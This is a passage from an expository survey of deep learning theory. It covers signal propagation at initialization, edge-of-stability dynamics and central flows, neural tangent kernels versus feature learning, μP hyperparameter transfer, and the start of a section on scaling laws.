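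A 30-layer network trained with the new rule but made no progress with the old one. With 22 layers, both rules worked, although the new one reduced the error sooner. The old rule worked there even though halving the variance 21 times leaves about half a millionth of it, so the calculation shows the danger but doesn't predict the depth at which training fails. It also has little to do with final accuracy, since the two rules gave error rates of 33.8% and 33.9% in a 14-layer network.

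### Two inputs in the same random network

*Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that in wide, deep ReLU networks with $v=2/n$, the total variance stays constant but the differences between inputs disappear with depth. The signal is then useless even though its size is right. Nearly all the remaining variance is between one random network and another. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch of examples, keeps the differences between inputs from disappearing.

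Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated what happens to two inputs in a very wide random network. Let the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the width, and the biases variance $\sigma_b^2$. For an activation $\phi$ such as tanh, which squashes any number into the range from $-1$ to $1$, the mean square of the signal settles at a fixed value $q^*$. After that, each layer multiplies a small squared distance between two inputs by

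$$\chi_1=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big],$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable and $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function. Large weights push inputs apart, and the flat ends of tanh pull them together. If $\chi_1$ is below 1, all inputs end up looking alike (the ordered phase). If it is above 1, even nearly identical inputs drift apart (the chaotic phase). In simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, the size of the signal settled within about four layers and the similarity between inputs within about twenty, both as calculated.

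In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) used this to predict which networks can be trained. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs shrink like $e^{-l/\xi}$ over $l$ layers, with $\xi=-1/\ln\chi_1$. They reasoned that training can succeed only if some of the difference reaches the output. In experiments with 10 to 300 layers, networks were trainable up to a depth of about $6\xi$, which is about 57 layers when $\chi_1$ is 0.9 and about 600 when it is 0.99. The limit was the same for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for two optimizers.

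The theory came before these experiments, but Schoenholz and colleagues took the number 6 from the results and could not explain it. The theory also correctly predicted that dropout would limit trainable depth. Dropping 1% of neuron outputs capped it at about 100 layers, because two copies of the same input then lose different neurons and drift apart. The calculation covers fully connected networks with bounded activations, so it excludes the ReLU. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) suggests that a value of $\chi_1$ near 1, the edge of chaos, is necessary but not sufficient for the best trainability.

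These formulas are exact only for infinitely wide networks. In a network of finite width, the factor at each layer is random, and a product of random factors is usually below its average. If every layer multiplied a distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average distance over many networks would stay constant, but the distance in a typical network would shrink by 1% every two layers.

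Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated the size of this effect. In ReLU networks with $v=2/n$, the typical squared signal shrinks by a fraction of about $2.5/N$ per layer. The typical value matters to developers because they train one network, not an average of many. After fifty layers, about 88% of the signal's squared value remains at a width of 1,000, but only 14% at a width of 64. For tanh networks with $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, raising $\sigma_w^2$ by about $8/N$ corrects for the effect. With this correction, the median squared gradient in networks of width 64 was 83% of its output value 96 layers below the output, compared with 8% without it. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the correction made shallow networks of this width slightly more accurate and deep ones much more accurate.

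### Learning without a nonlinearity

Once training starts, the weights are no longer independent random numbers, so these calculations stop applying. In deep linear networks, theorists can track the weights to the end of training.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied a network with one hidden layer in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. They used the singular value decomposition to split the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data into separate patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has a strength $s$. In data about living things, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish.

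Let $a$ be the size of the weights that carry a pattern into the hidden layer and $b$ the size of those that carry it out. The network's version of the pattern then has strength $u=ab$. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, $u$ obeys

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0},$$

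where $u_0$ is the starting value. Learning is slow at first because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other layer, which are still tiny. It then speeds up, and stops when $u$ reaches $s$. The time this takes is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so the network learns strong patterns first. Starting from $u_0=0.001$, the formula gives the following shares of each pattern's final strength.

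| Time | Pattern with $s=4$ | Pattern with $s=2$ | Pattern with $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | 43% | 3% | 1% |
| $2\tau$ | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| $4\tau$ | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| $6\tau$ | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Without a hidden layer, the equation would be $\tau\,du/dt=s-u$, and every pattern would reach half its strength at the same moment. The order of learning therefore comes from depth, even though the extra layer doesn't let the network compute any new functions.

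The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights already aligned with the patterns. Saxe and colleagues found it was still a good approximation for small random starting weights. A network with tanh neurons followed similar curves on the same task, which had 32 items with 1,000 features each, but they warned that this similarity probably depends on the problem. Researchers had already seen long plateaus followed by sudden improvement in simulations, and the theory explained this pattern and added a formula for the timing.

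Without the nonlinearity, a network can't learn even to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise, because no linear map does this. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the linear analysis to some ReLU networks by treating them as combinations of linear modules, and researchers have solved a few small nonlinear networks by other methods.

The equations for $a$ and $b$ imply that $a^2-b^2$ never changes, and this one result carries over to nonlinear networks. Simon and colleagues trace such conservation laws to symmetries. For example, doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights coming out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the sum of the squares of the incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of the squares of the outgoing weights, stays constant during training with infinitely small steps. Steps of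 ordinary size change it slightly.

### How large a step can be

The basic limit on step size follows from one line of algebra. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 S x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $S$ is the curvature. The slope is $Sx$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta S)\,x_t.$$

The distance shrinks only if $1-\eta S$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $S<2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit on $S$ is 200. The earlier one-parameter loss $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$ has curvature 1, which is why $\theta$ alternated forever at a learning rate of 2.

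The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). Textbook analyses guarantee progress by assuming that the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness while training networks on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set for every step. It rose to $2/\eta$ and then hovered there or slightly above for the rest of training, whatever the learning rate. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. They called this regime the edge of stability and noted that existing theory could not explain why training worked there.

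Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee supplied an explanation in 2023. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point $\bar w$, along the direction $u$ of greatest curvature, and are currently a distance $x$ away. The gradient there is approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+x\,S(\bar w)\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w),$$

where $L$ is the loss. The middle term causes the oscillation. Standard analyses leave out the last term, which points towards greater sharpness. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, each step also lowers the sharpness a little, by an amount that grows with $x^2$. Once the oscillations are large enough, the sharpness falls below $2/\eta$ and they die down.

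The toy loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2-3)^2$ shows this on a small scale. Its sharpness at a minimum is $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$, which is 10 at the solution $(1,3)$. With a learning rate of 0.25 the limit is 8, so gradient descent can't settle there. If it starts nearby, at $(1,\,3.01)$, the error $r=\theta_1\theta_2-3$ alternates in sign and grows from 0.01 to almost 2 in fifteen steps. Each step multiplies $\theta_1^2-\theta_2^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2r^2$, so large errors make the two parameters more equal. This lowers the sharpness, and training settles near $(1.34,\,2.23)$, where the sharpness is 6.8.

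### Following the average path

In a real network, several directions often oscillate at once and affect one another, sometimes chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by describing only the average path. When they average the approximate gradient over the oscillations, the middle term cancels because $x$ is positive as often as negative, but the term with $x^2$ remains. Writing $\sigma^2$ for the average of $x^2$, they obtain

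$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\Big].$$

They find $\sigma^2$ from the observation that the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$. Under this equation, the sharpness changes at the rate $\eta\langle\nabla S,-\nabla L\rangle-\tfrac12\eta\sigma^2\|\nabla S\|^2$. Setting the rate to zero gives

$$\sigma^2=\frac{2\,\langle\nabla S,-\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product. The resulting smooth path is the central flow. While the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A more general version handles several oscillating directions.

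Cohen and colleagues compared this path with real training for six architectures, including a vision transformer, a convolutional network and a small sequence transformer. The central flow generally stayed close to the actual weights throughout training, while gradient flow drifted far from them. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. Few theories of networks predict the path of all the weights this well.

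The loss along the central flow never rises, which explains how training can make steady progress while the measured loss jumps around. The equations also separate two effects of a higher learning rate. It moves the weights faster, and it lowers the limit $2/\eta$, which keeps the weights out of sharper regions.

The derivation is not rigorous, and it covers only training on the whole dataset at once, without momentum. The theory matches experiments less closely at high learning rates, with a logarithmic loss instead of a squared one, and with the ReLU, whose kink has no well-defined curvature. The experiments used small networks because calculating the flow takes a lot of computation. The theory also assumes the initial rise in sharpness without explaining it. Simon and colleagues report proofs that this rise occurs in deep linear networks, but no quantitative explanation of it in realistic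 ones.

### Batch sizes, schedules and optimizers

With random batches, developers have to adjust the learning rate $\eta$ when they change the batch size $B$. Training on $m$ examples takes $m/B$ steps, so the total movement along the average gradient is proportional to $\eta m/B$. The random error in each batch gradient has a variance proportional to $1/B$, so over all the steps these errors add a variance proportional to $\eta^2m/B^2$. For a given $m$, both quantities depend only on $\eta/B$, so doubling the batch size and the learning rate together should leave training almost unchanged.

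Simon and colleagues describe this linear scaling rule as a rule of thumb that theory later clarified. Theory gives a different rule for Adam and similar optimizers, which divide the gradient by its typical size. For small batches, that size comes mostly from noise, so it shrinks like $1/\sqrt B$. Repeating the calculation with this extra factor gives a learning rate proportional to $\sqrt B$, as Sadhika Malladi and colleagues argued in 2022.

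Neither rule determines which batch size to use. In a model that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018, reaching a given loss takes $1+B_c/B$ times the minimum number of steps and $1+B/B_c$ times the minimum number of examples, where $B$ is the batch size and $B_c$ is the critical batch size. Training with a batch size of $B_c/10$ takes only 10% more examples than the minimum but eleven times the minimum number of steps. With a batch size of $10B_c$, these two factors are swapped.

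Learning-rate schedules are another case in which theory caught up with practice. Many developers hold the learning rate constant for most of training and then lower it steadily to zero, and the loss drops noticeably during this cooldown. Fabian Schaipp and colleagues compared such loss curves with a bound from convex optimization in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling for Large Model Training* (2025). In its simplest form, for a constant learning rate, the theory says that the average loss over $T$ steps exceeds the minimum by at most

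$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2},$$

where $D$ is the starting distance from the minimum and $G$ is the steepest possible slope. A high learning rate shrinks the first term, which comes from the distance still to cover, but increases the second, which comes from overshooting. For the loss at the last step, a constant rate adds a logarithmic factor to the bound, and a cooldown removes it.

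The bound for the last step falls during a cooldown in much the same way as the real loss, although the theorem covers only convex functions and a network's loss isn't convex. Schaipp and colleagues used the bound to choose learning rates for longer runs and different schedules, and improved the training of language models with 124 million and 210 million parameters. Nobody has fully explained why the theorem works so well here.

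Theory has also helped with the design of optimizers. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. If the gradient matrix has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon discards the singular values in $\Sigma$ and moves the weights by $-\eta\,UV^\top$. When $\eta$ is small, this update lowers the loss the most of any change to the matrix that alters the layer's output by at most $\eta$ for every input of length 1. In practice, Muon uses an average of recent gradients and an approximate decomposition.

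In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, this rule would make all patterns grow at the same speed, so the weakest would finish first. The derivation covers a single layer and a single step, so experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting optimizer, Muon, trains better networks. Developers have since used it to train large language models.

RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam, adjusts the step size for each weight according to recent gradients. About a decade after it was introduced, Cohen and colleagues derived a central flow that explains its behaviour. They found that its oscillations also steer the weights towards less curved regions, where it can take larger steps. When they removed this effect from the equations, they found that much of the optimizer's speed depended on it.

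### From one step to the final network

The rule for a single training step is exact, and for deep linear networks it can be used to work out where training ends. From almost any starting point, training a linear network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons ends at the best approximation to the data that uses the $k$ strongest patterns. This works because, in suitable coordinates, the patterns don't affect one another and each follows its own short equation.

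An activation function removes this simplification. Consider a single ReLU neuron with one weight $\theta$ and no bias, trained to output 3 when its input is 1. If $\theta$ starts at 0.01, gradient descent moves it to 3. If it starts at $-0.01$, the output and the gradient are both zero, so the weight never moves. Two almost identical starting points therefore lead to different functions. In a large network, every neuron has a boundary like the one at $\theta = 0$ for every training example, and its position shifts as the earlier layers change.

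Small errors can also accumulate over thousands of steps. Existing bounds on the distance between gradient descent and gradient flow grow exponentially with training time. In practice the two stay much closer than these bounds guarantee while the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, but Cohen and colleagues note that this is unexplained.

Central flows track a real network over long stretches of training, but they take far more computation than training the network does. Computing the next part of the path requires the network's current gradient, its largest curvatures and how those curvatures change, all measured on the actual training data. The result is a list of weights, as training would have produced. Because the equations treat the loss as a black box, they do not explain what function those weights compute.

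## Limits of infinite width and what they predict

A modern network has too many weights for theorists to solve the equation for each one. But in a very wide layer no single neuron matters much, so they can replace the sum over neurons with an average over the probability distribution of the neurons' weights. This replacement is exact at infinite width. One version of the infinite-width limit also gives a formula for the function that training produces.

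### A random network as a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

and draw all the weights independently from a standard normal distribution. For a fixed input, the output is a sum of $N$ independent random terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a normal distribution as $N$ grows. The outputs for several inputs are jointly normal, with covariance

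$$K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')\big].$$

A random function with jointly normal values at every finite set of inputs is a Gaussian process. Radford Neal noticed in the 1990s that infinitely wide random networks with one hidden layer have this property, and two groups extended the result to deep networks in 2018. For deep networks, the covariance at each layer follows from the covariance at the layer before:

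$$K^{(l+1)}(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\big]+\beta^2,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are jointly normal with the covariances given by $K^{(l)}$, and $\beta^2$ is the contribution of the biases. This is the calculation behind the theory of signal propagation.

A function that measures how similar two inputs are, such as $K$, is called a kernel. If only the output weights $a_i$ are trained, a kernel is enough to calculate the average prediction of an infinitely wide network. In practice, training changes the other layers too, which requires a different kernel.

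### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose training changes the weights only slightly. The network is then close to its linear approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is linear in the parameters but not in the input. It amounts to linear regression with one feature per parameter, and each feature is the slope of the output with respect to that parameter. With squared loss and very small steps, the chain rule gives the change in the output on training example $i$:

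$$\frac{df(x_i)}{dt}=-\sum_{j=1}^n\Theta(x_i,x_j)\,\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The equation holds for any network, but in general $\Theta$ changes during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), which gave $\Theta$ its name, proved that at infinite width $\Theta$ starts at a value that does not depend on the random initial weights, and stays there during training.

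The network with one hidden layer shows why. Its tangent kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\sigma(w_i\cdot x')+a_i^2\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\sigma'(w_i\cdot x')\,x\cdot x'\Big],$$

which is an average over neurons, so the law of large numbers fixes its starting value. With 10,000 neurons, each neuron's contribution to the output carries a factor of 0.01. If every neuron changes by 0.01 in a helpful direction, the output changes by $10{,}000\times0.01\times0.01=1$. Small changes in the weights are therefore enough to fit the data, and they barely affect the average that defines the kernel.

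With a constant kernel, the equation for the outputs is easy to solve. If the average starting output is zero, the average prediction after training is

$$f(x)=\big(\Theta(x,x_1),\dots,\Theta(x,x_n)\big)\,H^{-1}y,$$

where $H$ is the table of kernel values between training inputs and $y$ is the list of labels. This is kernel regression, a method much older than modern neural networks. For example, train a very wide ReLU network on a single input of length 1 with the label 3. On other inputs of length 1, the formula predicts an average output of 1.41 at an angle of 60 degrees from the training input, 0.48 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees.

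The solution also gives the speed of learning. The component of the training error along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$. A component with $\lambda=10$ falls to 1% of its initial size by time 0.46, while one with $\lambda=0.1$ takes until time 46. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the training loss goes to zero, even though it isn't convex in the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that they are positive for inputs on a sphere and a large class of activation functions.

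Their theorem lets width go to infinity, but Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved a version for finite ReLU networks whose output is multiplied by a small constant. If the width exceeds a certain polynomial in the number of training examples, the depth and other quantities, the trained network's prediction on a given test input is close to that of kernel regression. Real networks are usually much narrower than such theorems require, so experiments are needed to determine whether the limit describes them.

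### How well the kernel describes real networks

In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues compared real training with the linear approximation. They trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, on 128 examples. The theory correctly predicted the mean and spread of the networks' outputs throughout training. In another experiment, a residual network (in which each block adds its output to a running signal) with 1,024 channels per layer learned the full CIFAR-10 training set, and its linear approximation followed a similar path.

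The agreement improved with width and got worse with more data. Lee and colleagues also kept the learning rates low. In lazy training with squared loss, the sharpness can't rise because the fixed kernel determines it. In ordinary training, the sharpness rises until the network reaches the edge of stability, so these networks must be outside the regime that the kernel describes.

Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate the exact kernel for convolutional networks, which let them measure the accuracy of infinitely wide networks on CIFAR-10. They compared these with finite networks that had 1,024 channels and used no data augmentation or batch normalization. The table gives test accuracies in percent. Pooling means averaging each feature over all positions in the image before the last layer.

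| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

Some shallow networks performed worse than their kernels, and pooling helped at every depth, as the kernel results predicted. But the best finite network beat the best kernel by about six points, and extra depth helped the networks without pooling far more than it helped their kernels. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that even a kernel calculated from a finite network's own gradients performs far worse than the network.

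The usual explanation is that the kernel limit has no feature learning. Each neuron's response to a given input stays almost fixed, so the network can't develop new features suited to the data. The weights in the lower layers still move, and together they affect the output (the second term in the formula for $\Theta$ comes from the first layer), so *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* is mistaken to describe the last layer as the only one that changes noticeably.

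A counting example shows how much this can matter. A cubic polynomial in 100 variables has 176,851 coefficients, but if it depends on only one direction in the input space, 100 numbers for the direction and four for the cubic are enough to describe it. A network can align its neurons' weights with that direction, whereas a kernel that treats all directions alike can't favour it. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks need fewer examples than kernel methods for problems with this kind of structure. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which starts from features the model has already learned, is close to lazy training.

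### Lazy and rich training

Whether a wide network learns features depends on the factor in front of the sum. With $1/N$ in place of $1/\sqrt N$, the network becomes

$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

To change the output by 1, the neurons now have to change by about 1 on average, however many there are. Since the gradient for each weight is proportional to $1/N$, the learning rate has to grow in proportion to $N$ for this to happen in a reasonable time. The hidden features then change substantially even at infinite width, which is called rich training.

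Four groups worked out this limit for networks with one hidden layer around 2018. Their approach, mean-field theory, replaces the list of neurons with a probability distribution $\rho_t$ over the weights $(a,w)$, so that

$$f_t(x)=\int a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\rho_t(a,w).$$

Training changes this distribution according to a partial differential equation, much as the equations for a fluid describe its flow without tracking individual molecules. The rich limit is more realistic than the lazy one, but it gives fewer explicit predictions because its equation rarely has a closed-form solution.

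Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that lazy training depends on the scale of a model's output and can happen in models of any size. For example, the model $\alpha(\theta^2-1)$ has one parameter, which starts at $\theta=1$, and has to output 3. With $\alpha=1$, $\theta$ has to reach 2, and the slope of the output with respect to $\theta$ doubles on the way. With $\alpha=100$, $\theta$ only has to reach about 1.015, and the slope changes by 1.5%. Multiplying the output by a larger factor means the parameters have to move less, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

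In their main demonstration, a teacher network with three hidden ReLU neurons labelled random inputs, and a larger student network was trained on those labels. With two-dimensional inputs, 15 examples and 20 student neurons, the student fitted the data almost perfectly whether its starting weights were small or large. Its neurons moved a long way and lined up with the teacher's three directions when the starting weights were small, but hardly moved and did not find those directions when the weights were large.

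This difference affected generalization. With 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 examples and 50 student neurons, the test loss rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at exactly the loss of the linear approximation. Chizat and colleagues also varied the student's width. Wide students generalized poorly with the factor $1/\sqrt N$, but their test loss stayed close to zero with $1/N$. The task favours feature learning because the target depends on only three directions in the input.

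The result was similar with real images. On CIFAR-10, a widened version of the standard network VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy in ordinary training and 61.7% in lazy training. Missing features can't explain the whole gap, since the lazy network got only 61.0% of its training images right. Its linear approximation was badly conditioned, so some errors shrank extremely slowly. Other methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84%, still below the ordinary network.

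### From two layers to the maximal-update parameterization

For a few years, mean-field theory covered only networks with one hidden layer. Greg Yang extended it to deep networks in a series of papers called Tensor Programs, which builds on the work on signal propagation and tracks the distribution of values in each layer as a very wide network computes and trains. In 2021 Yang and Edward Hu considered every way to scale starting weights and learning rates as powers of the width. If training neither diverges nor stalls as width grows, the limit is either lazy, with a fixed kernel, or rich. They called the scaling under which every layer learns as much as it can without diverging the maximal-update parameterization, or μP.

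The problem with the usual scaling is that one gradient step can add a term to the network's output that grows with width. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear network $f(x)=\sum_i v_iu_ix$ with $N$ hidden neurons, where the $u_i$ start with variance 1 and the $v_i$ with variance $1/N$. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds $\theta u_i$ to $v_i$ and $\theta v_i$ to $u_i$, where $\theta$ is of order 1. The new output contains the term $\theta x\sum_iu_i^2$, which is about $\theta Nx$.

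Dividing the learning rate by $N$ stops this growth but leaves the first layer almost unchanged. At a width of 10,000, each $u_i$ would move by only about a millionth of $\theta$. Under μP the two layers have different learning rates, $N$ for $u$ and $1/N$ for $v$, and the $v_i$ start with variance $1/N^2$. Both layers then learn at a rate that doesn't depend on width, and the output stays finite.

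Each unit in a hidden layer between two others of width $N$ sums $N$ terms. At the start of training these terms are independent, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt N$, and the starting weights keep a variance proportional to $1/N$, as in the rule of He and colleagues. The change made by a training step is correlated with the inputs, so its $N$ terms add up to something proportional to $N$. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so the learning rate has to be proportional to $1/N$.

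| | Input weights and biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting variance | Constant | $1/N$ | $1/N^2$ |
| Learning rate, stochastic gradient descent | $N$ | Constant | $1/N$ |
| Learning rate, Adam | Constant | $1/N$ | $1/N$ |

Each entry shows how the setting changes with width, but developers still have to find the constant that multiplies it. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, μP also changes the scaling of attention, which compares pairs of tokens by taking inner products of $d$-dimensional vectors. μP divides these inner products by $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$ because training makes the vectors correlated.

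### Tuning a small model to set up a large one

Under μP, the best constants should approach fixed values as width grows, so developers can tune a narrow network and reuse its settings in a wide one. Suppose Adam works best at width 256 with a learning rate of 0.0016 in every layer. For a network 16 times as wide, at width 4,096, μP lowers the learning rate to 0.0001 for the hidden and output weights and keeps it at 0.0016 for the input weights. The standard deviation of the starting weights falls by a factor of 4 in the hidden layers and 16 in the output layer. If each input to a hidden neuron has size 1 and all the weight changes push the neuron's value in the same direction, one step changes that value by about 0.4 at either width. Keeping the learning rate at 0.0016 for the hidden weights would have raised the change in the wide network to about 6.6.

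Yang and colleagues tested the idea on networks with widths from 256 to 8,192. Over this range, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten under the usual scaling but hardly moved under μP. Wider networks also had a lower training loss at the same settings under μP, which wasn't always true under the usual scaling.

Settings tuned on a 13-million-parameter model and transferred with μP to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. The search for these settings took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Copying settings from the small model without μP made training diverge.

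Their largest test was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They tuned a model of about 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller, using 7% of the compute needed to train the large one. The large model trained with the resulting settings had a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for one trained with the original settings. It did about as well overall as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, though worse on some tests. Yang and colleagues report two flaws in the comparison. They mistakenly used a different form of attention in the model with the original settings, and they trained the μP model with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones after numerical problems. The experiment shows that tuning a small model can produce a good large one, but these flaws make it unclear how much of the improvement came from μP.

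Developers have since adopted this approach for larger models. In 2025, the Technology Innovation Institute used a customized μP for its Falcon-H1 language models, which have up to 34 billion parameters. The same year, Meta described a related technique for Llama 4, called MetaP, which sets learning rates and starting weights layer by layer. Meta reported that the settings carried over between models of different width and depth.

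The method doesn't transfer dropout and weight decay settings well, because the right amount of regularization depends on the data as well as the size of the model. Yang and colleagues also found that transfer across depth worked for only one of two common transformer designs, and that the best scale for the initial weights changed with depth.

### Depth and mixtures of experts

Increasing a network's depth requires its own scaling rules. Each layer of a residual network adds a contribution to the signal. In a network of 100 layers, contributions of size 1 add up to about 10 if they are independent and to 100 if they all point the same way. Dividing each contribution by the square root of the depth stops the total from growing with depth in the independent case, and dividing by the depth does so in both cases. As depth goes to infinity, the signal changes randomly from layer to layer under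 the first scaling and smoothly under the second. Simon and colleagues report that transformers scaled in these two ways learn qualitatively different solutions, and that it isn't yet clear which limit is more important.

Many recent language models use mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Developers can scale such a model by adding experts, enlarging them or changing the share that is active, and each choice leads to a different limit. Researchers began to derive scaling rules for these models in 2025 and 2026. Theorists are still working out how the rules interact when a developer makes several of these changes at once.

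### Why transfer works at modest widths

The theory implies that the best settings converge as width goes to infinity, but not that they have nearly converged at a width of 256. Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle. The small model has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's. It must also be far from the limit in other respects, since there would be no reason to train the large model if the small one already computed the same function.

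The two requirements are compatible if extra width lowers the loss by about the same amount at every learning rate. The curve of loss against learning rate then moves down as the network gets wider, but its lowest point stays at the same learning rate. A proof would have to show that real networks behave this way.

Simon and colleagues cite studies by Lorenzo Noci and colleagues (2024), Nikhil Ghosh and colleagues (2025) and Soufiane Hayou (2025) as steps towards an explanation. These studies provide evidence that a few numbers derived from the spectra of large matrices settle quickly as width grows under μP and approximately determine the best settings. Sharpness is a natural candidate for one of these numbers, because networks with the same sharpness have the same upper limit on the learning rate. This explains part of the puzzle, but not why sharpness settles at much smaller widths than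 the loss does.

### Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones?

Simon and colleagues suggest that real networks may approximate infinite ones in the way that a grid approximates a continuous system. They call this the discretization hypothesis. For example, engineers often calculate how heat spreads through a metal plate by dividing it into a grid. The true temperature varies continuously, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation. Increasing a network's width and depth would be like making the grid finer. The hypothesis implies that finite size usually makes a network perform worse, and that its advantage is that it saves data, memory and computation.

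The success of μP is consistent with this view. Yang and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 at fixed settings, and the wider ones did at least as well as the narrower ones at nearly every point in training. The finite networks that beat their kernels don't refute the hypothesis, because the kernel describes the lazy limit, and the rich limit may be the right comparison. Roberts and Yaida instead start from a limit without feature learning and treat feature learning as a finite-width correction.

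According to Simon and colleagues, the hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that could not be obtained any other way. This condition is hard to meet, as the example of large learning rates shows. They keep training out of sharp regions of the loss, but central flows reproduce this effect with a smooth path, so the benefit doesn't strictly depend on finite steps. The hypothesis is also still imprecise, because different scalings lead to different infinite limits and it doesn't specify which one a given finite network approximates.

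The kernel theorems hold the training set fixed as width grows, but developers train language models on far more tokens than any layer has neurons. An infinitely wide network can fit any fixed training set exactly, so theorists can't use this limit to show how the loss of real models falls as they grow. For that, they have to let the amount of data and the size of the model increase together.

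## Laws that relate loss to size, data and compute

To find out how loss falls as models and datasets grow, developers train models that share an architecture but differ in size and amount of training data, record the final loss of each, and fit a curve to the results. This curve is called a scaling law, and they use it mainly to forecast the loss of a model that they can afford to train only once.

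### The three-term law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

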